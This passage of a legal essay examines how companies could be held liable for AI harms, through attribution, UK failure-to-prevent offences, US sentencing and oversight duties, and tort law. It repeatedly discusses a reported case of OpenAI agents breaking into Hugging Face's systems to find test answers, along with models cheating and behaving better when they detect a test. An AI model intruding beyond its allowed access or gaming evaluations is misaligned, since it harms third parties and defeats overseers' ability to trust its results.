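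The 2021 proposal covers only acts and requires no assumption about what the algorithm intended, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company had the state of mind the offence requires. Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) proposes that courts infer a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or software produced them. Thousands of loan decisions that disadvantage the same minority could support such an inference. But many of the worst AI accidents may happen only once, and a court could not infer a state of mind in this way from a single fatal collision.

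Anat Lior, another legal scholar, drew the analogy from agency law in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites her among the scholars who would make users and developers vicariously liable for conduct that would be a tort if the AI were a legal person. Her analogy assumes more than Diamantis's test for acts, because vicarious liability depends on a wrong. A court would first have to decide whether the system's behavior would count as intentional or careless if a person had done the same thing.

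The case for both analogies is partly about incentives. If a company answers for its human staff but not for the software that replaces them, it can reduce its liability by automating. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues against this result because it would reward companies for replacing writers, lawyers and doctors with AI. However, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for a satisfactory rule and finds that most available models fail them.

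A claimant must also establish whose system acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and nobody can tell whose agent approved this. The Hugging Face case is simpler in this respect, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

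### Using the system's traits as evidence about people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine a system's observable traits for evidence about the people who built and used it, rather than treat the software as an employee. The system's pursuit of goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its capacity to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. A diagram of who and what influenced the outcome would then help a court divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

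In their main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, the developer built a general-purpose tool, and no one can sue the software. Under their proposal, a court would examine what the system pursued, what it could predict and what restrained it, and then trace those traits to human choices.

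This proposal does not require a machine to have a guilty mind, but its three kinds of evidence are not equally reliable. A company chooses its safeguards, so weak ones are some evidence of how much care it took. The goals a system pursues are weaker evidence of what the company intended, because training can produce tendencies that nobody wanted. The training run that reinforced cheating in OpenAI's main model may help to explain its agents' behaviour, but it would support a claim that OpenAI intended that behaviour only if staff had known of the tendency and accepted it. In practice, operational agency is more useful for proving that a developer failed to take care than for treating the system's act as the company's own.

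### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, prefers negligence to vicarious liability. He accepts that an AI system can intend something. He argues that a system that hires a hitman in pursuit of a goal has an intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious. His objections to vicarious liability concern the limits of employment and the meaning of carelessness.

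The first objection is that much of what an AI agent does may fall outside the "scope of employment". Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and along the way it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. American agency law excludes from that scope an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to stretch the doctrine severely to cover the fraud.

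The best reply is that this limit exists because employees have private lives. A courier who crashes on a personal trip to the beach is not working, but an agent has no private life, and everything it does results from somebody's decision to run it. This reply is more persuasive against a developer that runs and monitors the agent than against a user who only wanted balloons. It also applies easily to OpenAI's agents, which were looking for answers to the test OpenAI had set them. An employee who cheats at an assigned task is usually still doing the employer's work, even if the employer has forbidden cheating.

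Vicarious liability is also hard to apply once a model has left its developer's control. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that publishes a model without training it to avoid harmful answers. A user downloads it, and it falsely describes a man as a convicted arsonist. The developer is not the model's employer at that point, just as a charity that once trained a young man is not his employer when he later commits a tort while working for someone else.

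Supporters of vicarious liability should concede this point. Diamantis's test would give the same result, since the developer can no longer monitor the model or shut it down. Supporters can reply that employers already face two kinds of claim, one for an employee's wrong and another for their own carelessness in hiring or supervision, and that a careless release would fall under the second. The defamed man might then have a claim, but only a duty-based one. If attribution were the only rule, a developer could escape liability by giving its model away.

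The case of the poisonous mushroom shows that one kind of claim can succeed where the other fails. A user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, the model says yes, and the user falls seriously ill. If the model made the answer up, a court might find the model negligent, as it would a professional who invented advice for a client. But if the model took the answer from a bad database that the developer had attached to it, the court would have to decide whether the model should have distrusted its own developer. If the model's reliance was reasonable, it committed no wrong for which the developer could be vicariously liable.

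The same result arises in human employment without causing much trouble. A hospital that carelessly prints a wrong dosage chart is at fault even if the nurse who follows it is blameless. Similarly, the user could sue the developer for supplying the database. Ramakrishnan's remaining complaint is that the developer would face an extra form of liability for the invented answer but not for the retrieved one, although the difference has no bearing on the developer's own fault.

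A court could avoid this by judging the model and database as one system, but then it would have to decide where the system ends. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who reveals suicidal thoughts to one chatbot and a week later asks another from the same company about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot may have had no warning, although the company did. He argues that such technical boundaries could also skew a developer's choice of safeguards.

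### Careless compared with whom?

The most serious objection is that it is hard to decide whether a model was careless. A court could compare its error rate with that of competent people doing the same work. Ramakrishnan points out that this becomes circular if most doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, because the model's errors then set the standard for judging it. A general-purpose system may have no comparison group. He imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down, and asks which people or machines a court should compare it with. Other assistants may use different models, more computing power or different supporting software.

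In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the average for all people and machines doing the same kind of thing. For example, if people drive 90 million miles with 90 accidents and self-driving cars drive 10 million miles with five, the combined rate is 0.95 accidents per million miles, so a self-driving model with a rate of 0.7 passes. If self-driving cars later drive 90 million miles and people drive 10 million, with each group's accident rate unchanged, the combined rate falls to 0.55 and the same model fails.

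This standard becomes stricter as safer systems spread, but it can leave victims without compensation. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (2024), Diamantis accepted that a company would owe nothing for a fatal malfunction if its cars had fewer accidents than the baseline. The standard also leaves much of Ramakrishnan's objection unanswered. If one diagnostic model handles nearly every case, it largely determines the combined average. Running a household also has no obvious equivalent to accidents per mile.

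Courts seldom need statistics to judge people. A jury can find a housekeeper careless for leaving a pan on a lit stove without knowing how often housekeepers start fires. It could judge an AI assistant the same way, by considering what precaution a sensible person would have taken. This works for recognisable blunders, but not when an AI produces a wrong diagnosis from a medical image without any intelligible reasoning. In such a case it makes more sense to examine whether the developer itself took care in testing the model and in telling doctors how reliable it was.

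### Where attribution would help victims

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability would fill some serious gaps. American negligence law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss to a stranger, and it protects people from emotional distress only in limited circumstances. A developer that carelessly releases a model that tends to defraud people might therefore owe the victims nothing. Attributing the model's conduct to the company would solve this by treating the fraud as an intentional wrong for which the company must answer.

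One of Ramakrishnan's examples resembles the Hugging Face incident. In it, a model repeatedly enters a company's online database and damages nothing, but the company spends heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a person did it, because others may also be at fault. A testing firm may have missed the tendency, for example, and nobody could plausibly call that firm the model's employer. This is a good reason to keep negligence, but not a reason to reject attribution for a developer that runs its own agents. Some bills would make a similar choice by statute.

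### Google's summaries and the difference between speech and action

Attribution has advanced further for what AI systems write. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own statements. Two publishers had complained about the summaries shown for a search suggested by Google's autocomplete, which combined the name of their online shop with the German word for a scam. One summary began with "yes" and described dubious business practices. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers.

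Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed, because the summaries reworded and organised the material and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It added that the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages for statements the owners had never made. The court held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. This reasoning is close to the control half of Diamantis's test. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links, because being able to find out that a statement is false does not excuse making it.

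The ruling is fairly narrow. It is a preliminary injunction, which German law allows without proof of fault, and each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. The court suggested that a duty to check a summary might arise only after a complaint, but it did not have to settle the point because the publishers had complained. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. The company maintains that its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

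A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused. As Schneier recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's words, just as it was for the rest of its website.

An AI's speech is easier to attribute to the company than its other actions because the company publishes it on its own site, to its own users, and usually no one else could be the speaker. The meaning of the speech also does not depend on what the software intended. The Munich court interpreted the summaries as a reasonable reader would, which is how German courts interpret human statements too. An agent may act on someone else's computer, after contributions from a developer, a deployer and a user. Whether it did wrong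 can depend on permission, purpose or care, which cannot be determined from the act alone.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lies between these cases. The logs can show that OpenAI's agents entered without permission, and OpenAI's control over them is a strong reason to treat the entry as the company's own act. But California's anti-hacking statute applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access, and the entry alone does not show what anyone at OpenAI knew. This may be why LASST's lawsuit alleges knowledge or wilful blindness among OpenAI's staff as well as the agents' conduct.

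## How does corporate law penalise a failure to prevent wrongdoing?

Attribution makes a company liable for an act even if the company tried hard to prevent it, but several other rules of corporate law depend on how hard it tried. British courts can convict a company of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud. American judges can reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme, meaning policies, training, checks and discipline to keep its staff within the law. Shareholders can sue directors who made no effort to oversee the business, and in a few industries prosecutors can charge senior officers who had the power to stop a violation. These rules are designed for human wrongdoers, but Slabe has proposed adapting the British offences to AI developers.

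### Britain's failure-to-prevent offences

Parliament created the first of these offences in section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*. A company commits the offence if someone associated with it bribes another person to win business or a business advantage for the company. Anyone who performs services on the company's behalf is associated with it, so a freelance sales agent abroad counts as well as an employee. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew of the bribe. But the company has a complete defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribes.

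The prosecutor must prove the bribe beyond reasonable doubt, but the briber need not have been convicted, as the Ministry of Justice's 2011 guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, explained. The company need only show that its procedures were more likely than not adequate.

Parliament reused this design for helping others evade tax in the *Criminal Finances Act 2017*, and for fraud in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*.

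| Offence | What the associated person must do | Must the aim be to benefit the company? | Companies covered | What the company must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery (2010) | Bribe someone | Yes | Any size | It had adequate procedures |
| Tax evasion (2017) | Criminally help someone else evade tax | No | Any size | It had reasonable procedures, or could not reasonably be expected to have any |
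| Fraud (2023) | Commit a listed fraud offence | Yes, or to benefit its clients | Large only | The same as for tax evasion |

A company is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The usual punishment for all three offences is a fine, with no upper limit in the Crown Court.

The newer offences have hardly reached the courts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the first prosecution under the 2017 Act. The case concerns an alleged fraud over research tax credits and has a provisional trial date in September 2027. The fraud offence took effect on 1 September 2025, and nearly a year later another firm, Trowers & Hamlins, found no reported prosecutions or settlements under it.

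Prosecutors may also need failure-to-prevent offences less now that they can attribute senior managers' crimes to the company. Clifford Chance (2026) points out that attribution covers more crimes and requires no proof that the manager meant to benefit the company. It also leaves the company no defence of reasonable procedures. That weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a company with reasonable procedures can still be convicted. The same problem would arise if a legislature created a failure-to-prevent offence for AI and also treated an AI system's conduct as its developer's own.

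None of the three offences applies when an AI system acts on its own, because each requires an associated person who commits a crime. If a salesman uses a chatbot to defraud customers, his employer may have to defend its procedures for preventing fraud. But if the chatbot devises the deception without him, nobody has committed the underlying fraud. Superior responsibility does not apply without a human subordinate, for the same reason.

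### What counts as reasonable procedures

Ministers must publish guidance on preventive procedures under all three Acts. The guidance on bribery and fraud sets out six principles, which the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) summarised in November 2025. Senior managers should show that they will not tolerate the crime. The company should assess its risks in writing, adopt procedures in proportion to them, check the people who act for it, train its staff, and monitor whether the procedures work. The fraud guidance also advises companies to learn from whistleblowers and from information about their own sector.

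For an AI developer, that last point would mean studying accidents at other laboratories. Slabe reports that Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations after the Hugging Face breach and found three intrusions it had not noticed. A developer that heard about the breach and did not check its own evaluations would struggle to argue that its procedures were reasonable.

Departing from the suggestions in the Ministry of Justice's guidance creates no presumption against a company, and the SFO warns that no preset answers will guarantee a favourable assessment. The ministry accepts that no procedures can prevent all bribery, and the SFO accepts that an isolated failure does not make a programme ineffective. Both positions guard against judging by hindsight, which troubled the appeal judges in *Bemba*.

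Few companies have tested the defence at trial. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about thirty employees, which had argued that a business of its size needed only simple controls. Larger companies usually negotiate instead. In *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd*, Mr Justice Hilliard (2026) approved a deferred prosecution agreement with a British defence company. Under these agreements, prosecutors suspend the charges while the company pays a penalty and keeps to certain terms.

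Ultra accepted that it had lacked adequate procedures when people working for it allegedly arranged bribes to win contracts in Oman and Algeria, although it had a compliance programme at the time. The SFO counted the programme's ineffectiveness as a reason to prosecute, but also cited the programme among its reasons for settling. When calculating the penalty, the SFO accepted that Ultra's efforts to prevent bribery suggested lesser culpability, but these efforts did not change the result because the alleged bribery had continued for a long time and involved national officials.

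The SFO put the harm at £6.79 million, most of it profit that Ultra had hoped to make, and multiplied this by three. Reductions then cut the penalty by just over half, to £10,083,150. Ultra had to pay even though both its Algerian bids failed and the Omani contract cost it £31.8 million. It also paid £4.8 million towards the investigation, according to the SFO's *Ultra Electronics Holdings Limited (formerly plc)*.

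Ultra's changes after the alleged bribery helped it more than its earlier compliance programme did. New owners had replaced the board and senior managers, appointed a chief compliance officer and cut back the use of local agents. The judge gave particular weight to Ultra now being effectively a different company. Treating AI developers this way would give them a strong reason to fix their problems even after a serious failure, but developers who expected such treatment would have less to fear from the failure itself.

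### A discount for precautions in American sentencing

The United States has no general failure-to-prevent offence. Its federal courts consider a company's precautions mainly after convicting it. The Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, in force since 1991, give judges a formula for the fine. The base fine is the largest of the company's gain, the loss it caused deliberately, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure set by the seriousness of the offence. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which sets the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine.

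Every company starts with five points. The judge adds points if senior staff took part, the company has offended before or it obstructed justice. An effective compliance programme removes three points. Cooperating with investigators and accepting responsibility removes two, or five if the company also reports the offence promptly and before the government is about to find out.

Suppose a company recklessly causes a $20 million loss through a federal crime. No senior manager took part, and the company has a clean record. It did not report itself, but it cooperates and accepts responsibility.

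| Step | Without an effective programme | With an effective programme |
|---|---|---|
| Base fine | $20 million | $20 million |
| Starting score | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −2 | −2 |
| Compliance programme | 0 | −3 |
| Culpability score | 3 | 0 |
| Multipliers | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Range for the fine | $12 million to $24 million | $1 million to $4 million |

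The programme reduces the top of the range by $20 million. But a company with no programme could reach the same lower range by reporting itself, because the five points deducted for self-reporting also bring the starting score to zero. The formula can therefore reward prompt confession as much as prevention. The two rewards partly support each other, because a company that monitors itself is more likely to be able to confess in time.

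A company loses the credit for its programme if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence, and usually if a senior manager took part in the offence or deliberately ignored it. Judges have rarely awarded the credit, and the Sentencing Commission counted only 11 recipients among the nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced in the first thirty years. Having a written policy is therefore not enough to earn it. Good programmes may still be rewarded before sentencing, because prosecutors also consider them when deciding whether to bring charges, and the best-run companies may never reach sentencing.

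The guidelines have been advisory since 2005, and they apply only once a company has been convicted. If no crime covers what an AI agent did, the discount gives its developer no reason to prevent it.

### Directors who fail to oversee

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the business. The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a modest settlement of the shareholders' claim against Caremark's directors and said such claims were possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

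In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which concerned a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable for failing to prevent wrongdoing only if they acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job. Shareholders can prove this by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for bringing important risks to the board, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored what it revealed. Carelessness is not enough, and the shareholders in *Stone* lost because the bank had a reporting system that the board had reason to trust.

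Two later cases showed what a sufficient claim looks like. One arose after contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015. The company argued that government inspectors visited its plants regularly. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court said the inspections did not show any effort by the board to oversee food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

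Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed it to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no means of monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash, and afterwards treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers settled for $237.5 million.

That money went to Boeing, not to the families of the dead. Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders normally sue for a breach on the company's behalf. Victims must bring their own claims under tort law. OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must also consider the public interest, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that obligation.

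The duty is also weaker where few binding safety laws exist. Delaware law gives directors wide freedom to take business risks but does not allow them to let the company knowingly break the law. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety rules, which made it easier to argue that their boards had neglected a legal obligation. SolarWinds, a software company, suffered a major cyberattack in 2020 that also exposed its customers. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder claim against its directors, noting that the shareholders had identified no binding cybersecurity law that the directors had let the company break.

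An AI developer's directors are in a position closer to that of SolarWinds' directors than Boeing's, although new state AI laws are changing that. OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee, so shareholders would struggle to argue that it had no oversight system. They would have to show that the warnings of May and June reached the directors, but according to public accounts, those warnings went to staff below the board. A second intrusion would put the directors at greater risk of liability, because they all know about the first.

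### Officers and banks

Under some American statutes, senior officers can be held liable for a violation they neither committed nor knew about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it also upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in one of the chain's warehouses and returned months later to find the problem unsolved. Park said he had delegated the work to people he trusted. The court held that he was responsible because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had failed to do so.

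The trial judge had fined Park $250. Congress classed these offences as minor, but they can carry up to a year in prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg-company executives to three months each after a salmonella outbreak. The doctrine gives officers a personal reason to check that their subordinates have fixed a known problem. But it depends on statutes for food, medicines and a few other dangers to the public, and no equivalent statute covers AI.

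Slabe uses *Dotterweich* and *Park* to argue that his offence would suit American law, noting that officers have a defence if they can show they were powerless to prevent the violation. The parallel is weaker on the burden of proof. Under *Park*, the officer only has to produce some evidence of being powerless, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer was not powerless. Slabe would make the developer prove its defence.

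His better precedent is the federal law that requires banks to maintain a programme for detecting money laundering. A bank that wilfully fails to do so commits a crime even if no criminal uses its accounts. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to violate this rule. It had kept its compliance budget flat while its business grew, and for six years it left about 92 per cent of its transactions by value unmonitored. Criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and the bank paid about $3 billion in penalties.

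This is the purest duty-based offence of those discussed so far, since the inadequate programme is itself the crime. Applied to AI, it could punish a developer for ignoring an alarm even if the system then harmed nobody. But prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness, and legislators would have to specify what the programme must contain, as decades of detailed regulation have done for banks.

### Slabe's offence for AI developers

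Slabe modelled his proposal on Britain's fraud offence. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, whatever the system knew or intended, and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system. Using it internally would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

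Slabe's offence is triggered by harm, whereas the British offences are triggered by acts that are always wrong, such as bribery and fraud. Harm can result from conduct that would be innocent in a person. A diagnostic system that misses a tumour may cause a death even though it works better than most doctors. Under Slabe's offence, its developer would have to prove in a criminal court that it had taken care. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez suggest in their *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (2024), written for the Council of Europe, that the law might treat the risk as socially acceptable when a chatbot defames someone once in 10,000 uses. A statute could deal with the problem by listing the harmful events it covers, such as unauthorised entry into a computer, instead of covering all harm above a threshold.

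Slabe gives three reasons for preferring his proposed failure-to-prevent offence to Diamantis's proposal to treat AI conduct as the company's own. First, attribution would make the company guilty however good its safeguards were. Second, a court would still need to find a corporate state of mind, and the pattern of harmful conduct from which Diamantis would infer one may be difficult and expensive to prove. Third, prosecutors would have to fit a machine's behaviour to the elements of a crime written for people.

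The first reason is the strongest if the purpose of the offence is to condemn carelessness. The second applies mainly to one-off accidents, which form no pattern. The third helps prosecutors, but it also exposes the developer of a useful medical system to a criminal charge.

He also rejects strict criminal liability, which American courts have largely confined to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He argues that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would deter useful work and weaken the condemnation that a conviction should express. He adds that activities subject to strict liability usually have a narrow purpose, such as transporting nuclear waste, whereas AI has many beneficial uses.

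Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, disagrees with Slabe and would create strict liability offences for developers whose agents pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to a whole society or its infrastructure. He compares these developers to chemical manufacturers, which can be strictly liable for poisoning air or water. The comparison weakens Slabe's last argument, because the chemical industry makes about as many useful products as any other, but it doesn't affect Slabe's argument about condemnation. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez also consider strict criminal liability for everyone involved in an AI system disproportionate. Slabe leaves room for strict liability in tort law and for regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline.

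### The offence applied to OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident would easily meet most of what Slabe's two elements require, since OpenAI's internal evaluation would count as deployment. But it may not meet the threshold for serious harm. If that threshold were set at deaths or enormous losses, the offence would exclude the incident that prompted the proposal. Slabe asks how many near misses society will tolerate, but an offence that requires serious harm would not punish a near miss.

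If the harm were sufficient, OpenAI would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. It could argue that it had isolated the test environment and that its monitoring had worked well enough to raise an alert. The prosecutor would answer that a developer that lowers its usual safeguards must take more care with the remaining ones. As with superior responsibility, the decision to resume the evaluations in early July would probably be the hardest for OpenAI to defend.

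Having the warnings split among different teams might protect individual executives from superior responsibility, but it would count against the company under Slabe's offence, because reasonable procedures would include some way of passing warnings between teams.

American courts can supervise a convicted company's safety programme, as Slabe wants. Slabe's offence would fit English law more easily, but English courts lack this power. Hilliard approved the agreement with Ultra partly because it included requirements that a court could not have imposed as punishment after a conviction. An English version of the offence might therefore reform more companies through settlements than through trials.

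### Can a court say what reasonable alignment work is?

The first main objection to the proposal is that nobody has settled what reasonable care means in alignment. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez call this a "negligence dilemma", because a developer can foresee that its system may cause harm but not how. They reject both the conclusion that the developer is never at fault, because it could not predict the particular accident, and the conclusion that it is always at fault, because it knew that some accident was possible. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out cannot plead that tigers are unpredictable, since that is why they are caged. They suggest limiting criminal liability to people who depart from state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

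In a failure-to-prevent case, a court can assess whether an AI developer isolated a dangerous test, read its logs, gave someone the authority to stop it and acted on an alarm. It would be much harder to decide whether the developer should have trained the model with different rewards, because experts disagree about which methods work. Slabe cites a finding by METR that frontier models routinely try to cheat. If every leading developer's models do this, a court cannot easily infer that one developer trained its models carelessly, but it can still ask why a company that knew about the cheating relied on weak containment.

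The offence would therefore give companies a more reliable incentive to invest in containment and monitoring than in research into better training. Because the company bears the burden of proof, uncertainty about training would also bring the offence closer to strict liability.

Industry standards could reduce the uncertainty. Krook sees them emerging for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He points to the English medical negligence rule that a doctor may rely on a practice that a responsible body of professionals accepts, provided it withstands logical scrutiny. This condition matters for AI because a few companies could otherwise set a low standard together and then cite it in their defence. Slabe's outline also lacks the official guidance that accompanies each British offence. Adding it would help, but regulators would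 need to revise guidance on AI far more often than on bribery.

### Would the defence reward paperwork?

The other main objection is that a company can produce policies, training records and risk assessments more cheaply than it can make a system safe. A prosecutor or jury may then mistake the documents for actual safety work, and compliance departments have an interest in encouraging that mistake.

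British practice gives some reassurance that written policies alone do not protect a company. A&O Shearman's *UK SFO new corporate compliance guidance* observes that in every Serious Fraud Office (SFO) prosecution or settlement for failure to prevent bribery so far, the company had policies that its people sidestepped or failed to enforce, and those policies did not establish the defence. The SFO also tells companies that a programme must be more than a "paper exercise", and that it will examine how policies affect what staff do. But these prosecutions and settlements are only the cases in which the SFO acted, so we cannot tell from them how often it left a company alone because its documents were impressive.

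Prosecutors would also find AI harder to investigate than bribery. A bribery investigator can compare a rule about sales agents with the payments they received. An AI developer may hold thousands of pages of test results that look thorough but miss the behaviour that later causes harm, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Investigators would need access to the model and its logs, and people able to repeat the tests. METR describes such an investigation as complex and expensive, which Slabe cites as a reason to avoid Diamantis's approach. But the offence he proposes would require much of the same work once a developer raised its defence.

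A legislature could make paperwork less useful by directing courts to consider the decisions a developer made under pressure, such as whether it delayed a release or stopped a test when its own monitoring found a problem. It could also borrow from the English sentencing guidelines for bribery, which let a judge measure harm as the money a company saved by not taking proper precautions. A developer that wrote an excellent safety policy but declined to pay for the monitoring it described would then face a fine based on what that monitoring would have cost.

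## How do courts judge AI developers under existing tort law?

A person injured by an AI system can sue its developer under existing tort law, without waiting for new legislation. The claim doesn't require a crime, as a failure-to-prevent offence does, or a conviction, as a compliance discount does. Most claimants argue that the developer was careless (negligence), that it sold a defective product (product liability), or both. The two claims often depend on the same evidence.

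### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A claimant in negligence must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells an AI model to make money, which it does by hacking into strangers' bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended the hacking, but the developer could arguably have foreseen it.

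Duty is usually the easiest element to prove when a model causes physical injury, because the general duty of reasonable care applies. The bank customers would find it harder to prove, because their loss would be purely financial. Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty even when the harm was foreseeable. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who caught Covid-19 from him, partly because such claims would burden the community. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss some claims against AI developers on similar grounds, so that liability does not keep useful models off the market.

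A developer's liability is less clear when a person misuses its model to commit a crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would find that hard to argue, because many of them publicly acknowledge the danger. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable misuse, and states may likewise differ in how they treat AI developers.

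To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a jury considers what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring industry standards is strong evidence of carelessness. Jurors do not have to understand a model's inner workings, just as courts do not need to explain how the brain works in cases about human error. Ramakrishnan points out that in cases about car design, courts examine the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall fatality rate for that line of cars.

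The requirement of damage could have defeated a claim by Hugging Face. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel engineer sent critical emails to thousands of the company's employees. Intel complained of lost working time and the effort of trying to block him. California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. Ramakrishnan cites the case to show that tort law offers no remedy when a model repeatedly enters a database without harming it. Hugging Face could reply that it had to rebuild systems and replace credentials, which is closer to property damage than reading unwanted emails.

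### How strict is product liability?

Product liability makes commercial sellers answer for injuries that defective products cause, even to people who never bought them. Lawyers often call this strict liability, a label that fits some kinds of defect better than others.

| Type of claim | What makes the product defective | Does the seller's care matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | One item departs from its intended design | No |
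| Design defect, risk-utility test | The risks of the design outweigh its benefits | Largely, because the test weighs the same factors as negligence |
| Design defect, consumer expectations test | The product is less safe than ordinary users expect | Not formally, but such failures usually suggest carelessness |
| Failure to warn | The product lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable danger | Largely |

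The strictest rule covers manufacturing defects, such as a flaw in the glass that makes a cola bottle explode. It rarely applies to AI because a model's bad tendencies usually exist in every copy, so a claimant would normally have to allege a defective design or a missing warning.

Under the risk-utility test, California tells jurors to consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its costs and disadvantages would have been. A jury would weigh much the same things to decide whether a company had been careless. The main difference is the burden of proof. Once the claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Similarly, a company defending itself against one of Britain's failure-to-prevent offences must prove that it had reasonable procedures.

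The consumer expectations test is stricter than negligence in theory, since a company can fail it after taking every reasonable precaution. But a product that is clearly less safe than its users expect was usually designed or tested badly. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that the test often gives the same result as a negligence rule that lets juries infer carelessness from the accident.

He also worries that product liability would focus jurors on the finished model rather than the process that produced it. Developers discover a model's behaviour through training more than they design it. If a developer gave the model sensible instructions but skipped a test that would have revealed a dangerous tendency, asking jurors about "an alternative design" could confuse them. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours product liability for AI, replies that claimants can use a developer's choices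 about data and testing as evidence of a defect. She is right that the evidence would be admissible, but a negligence instruction would make it clearer to jurors how to use it.

### Garcia and Raine

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, and a Senate bill would settle the question for AI. The first major ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, holding that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

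The ruling let Garcia try to prove her case but did not find the chatbot defective. Ramakrishnan notes that a settlement covering her case and four related ones was reported in January 2026. A settlement compensates the family but leaves the law uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues had predicted this difficulty, since the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment.

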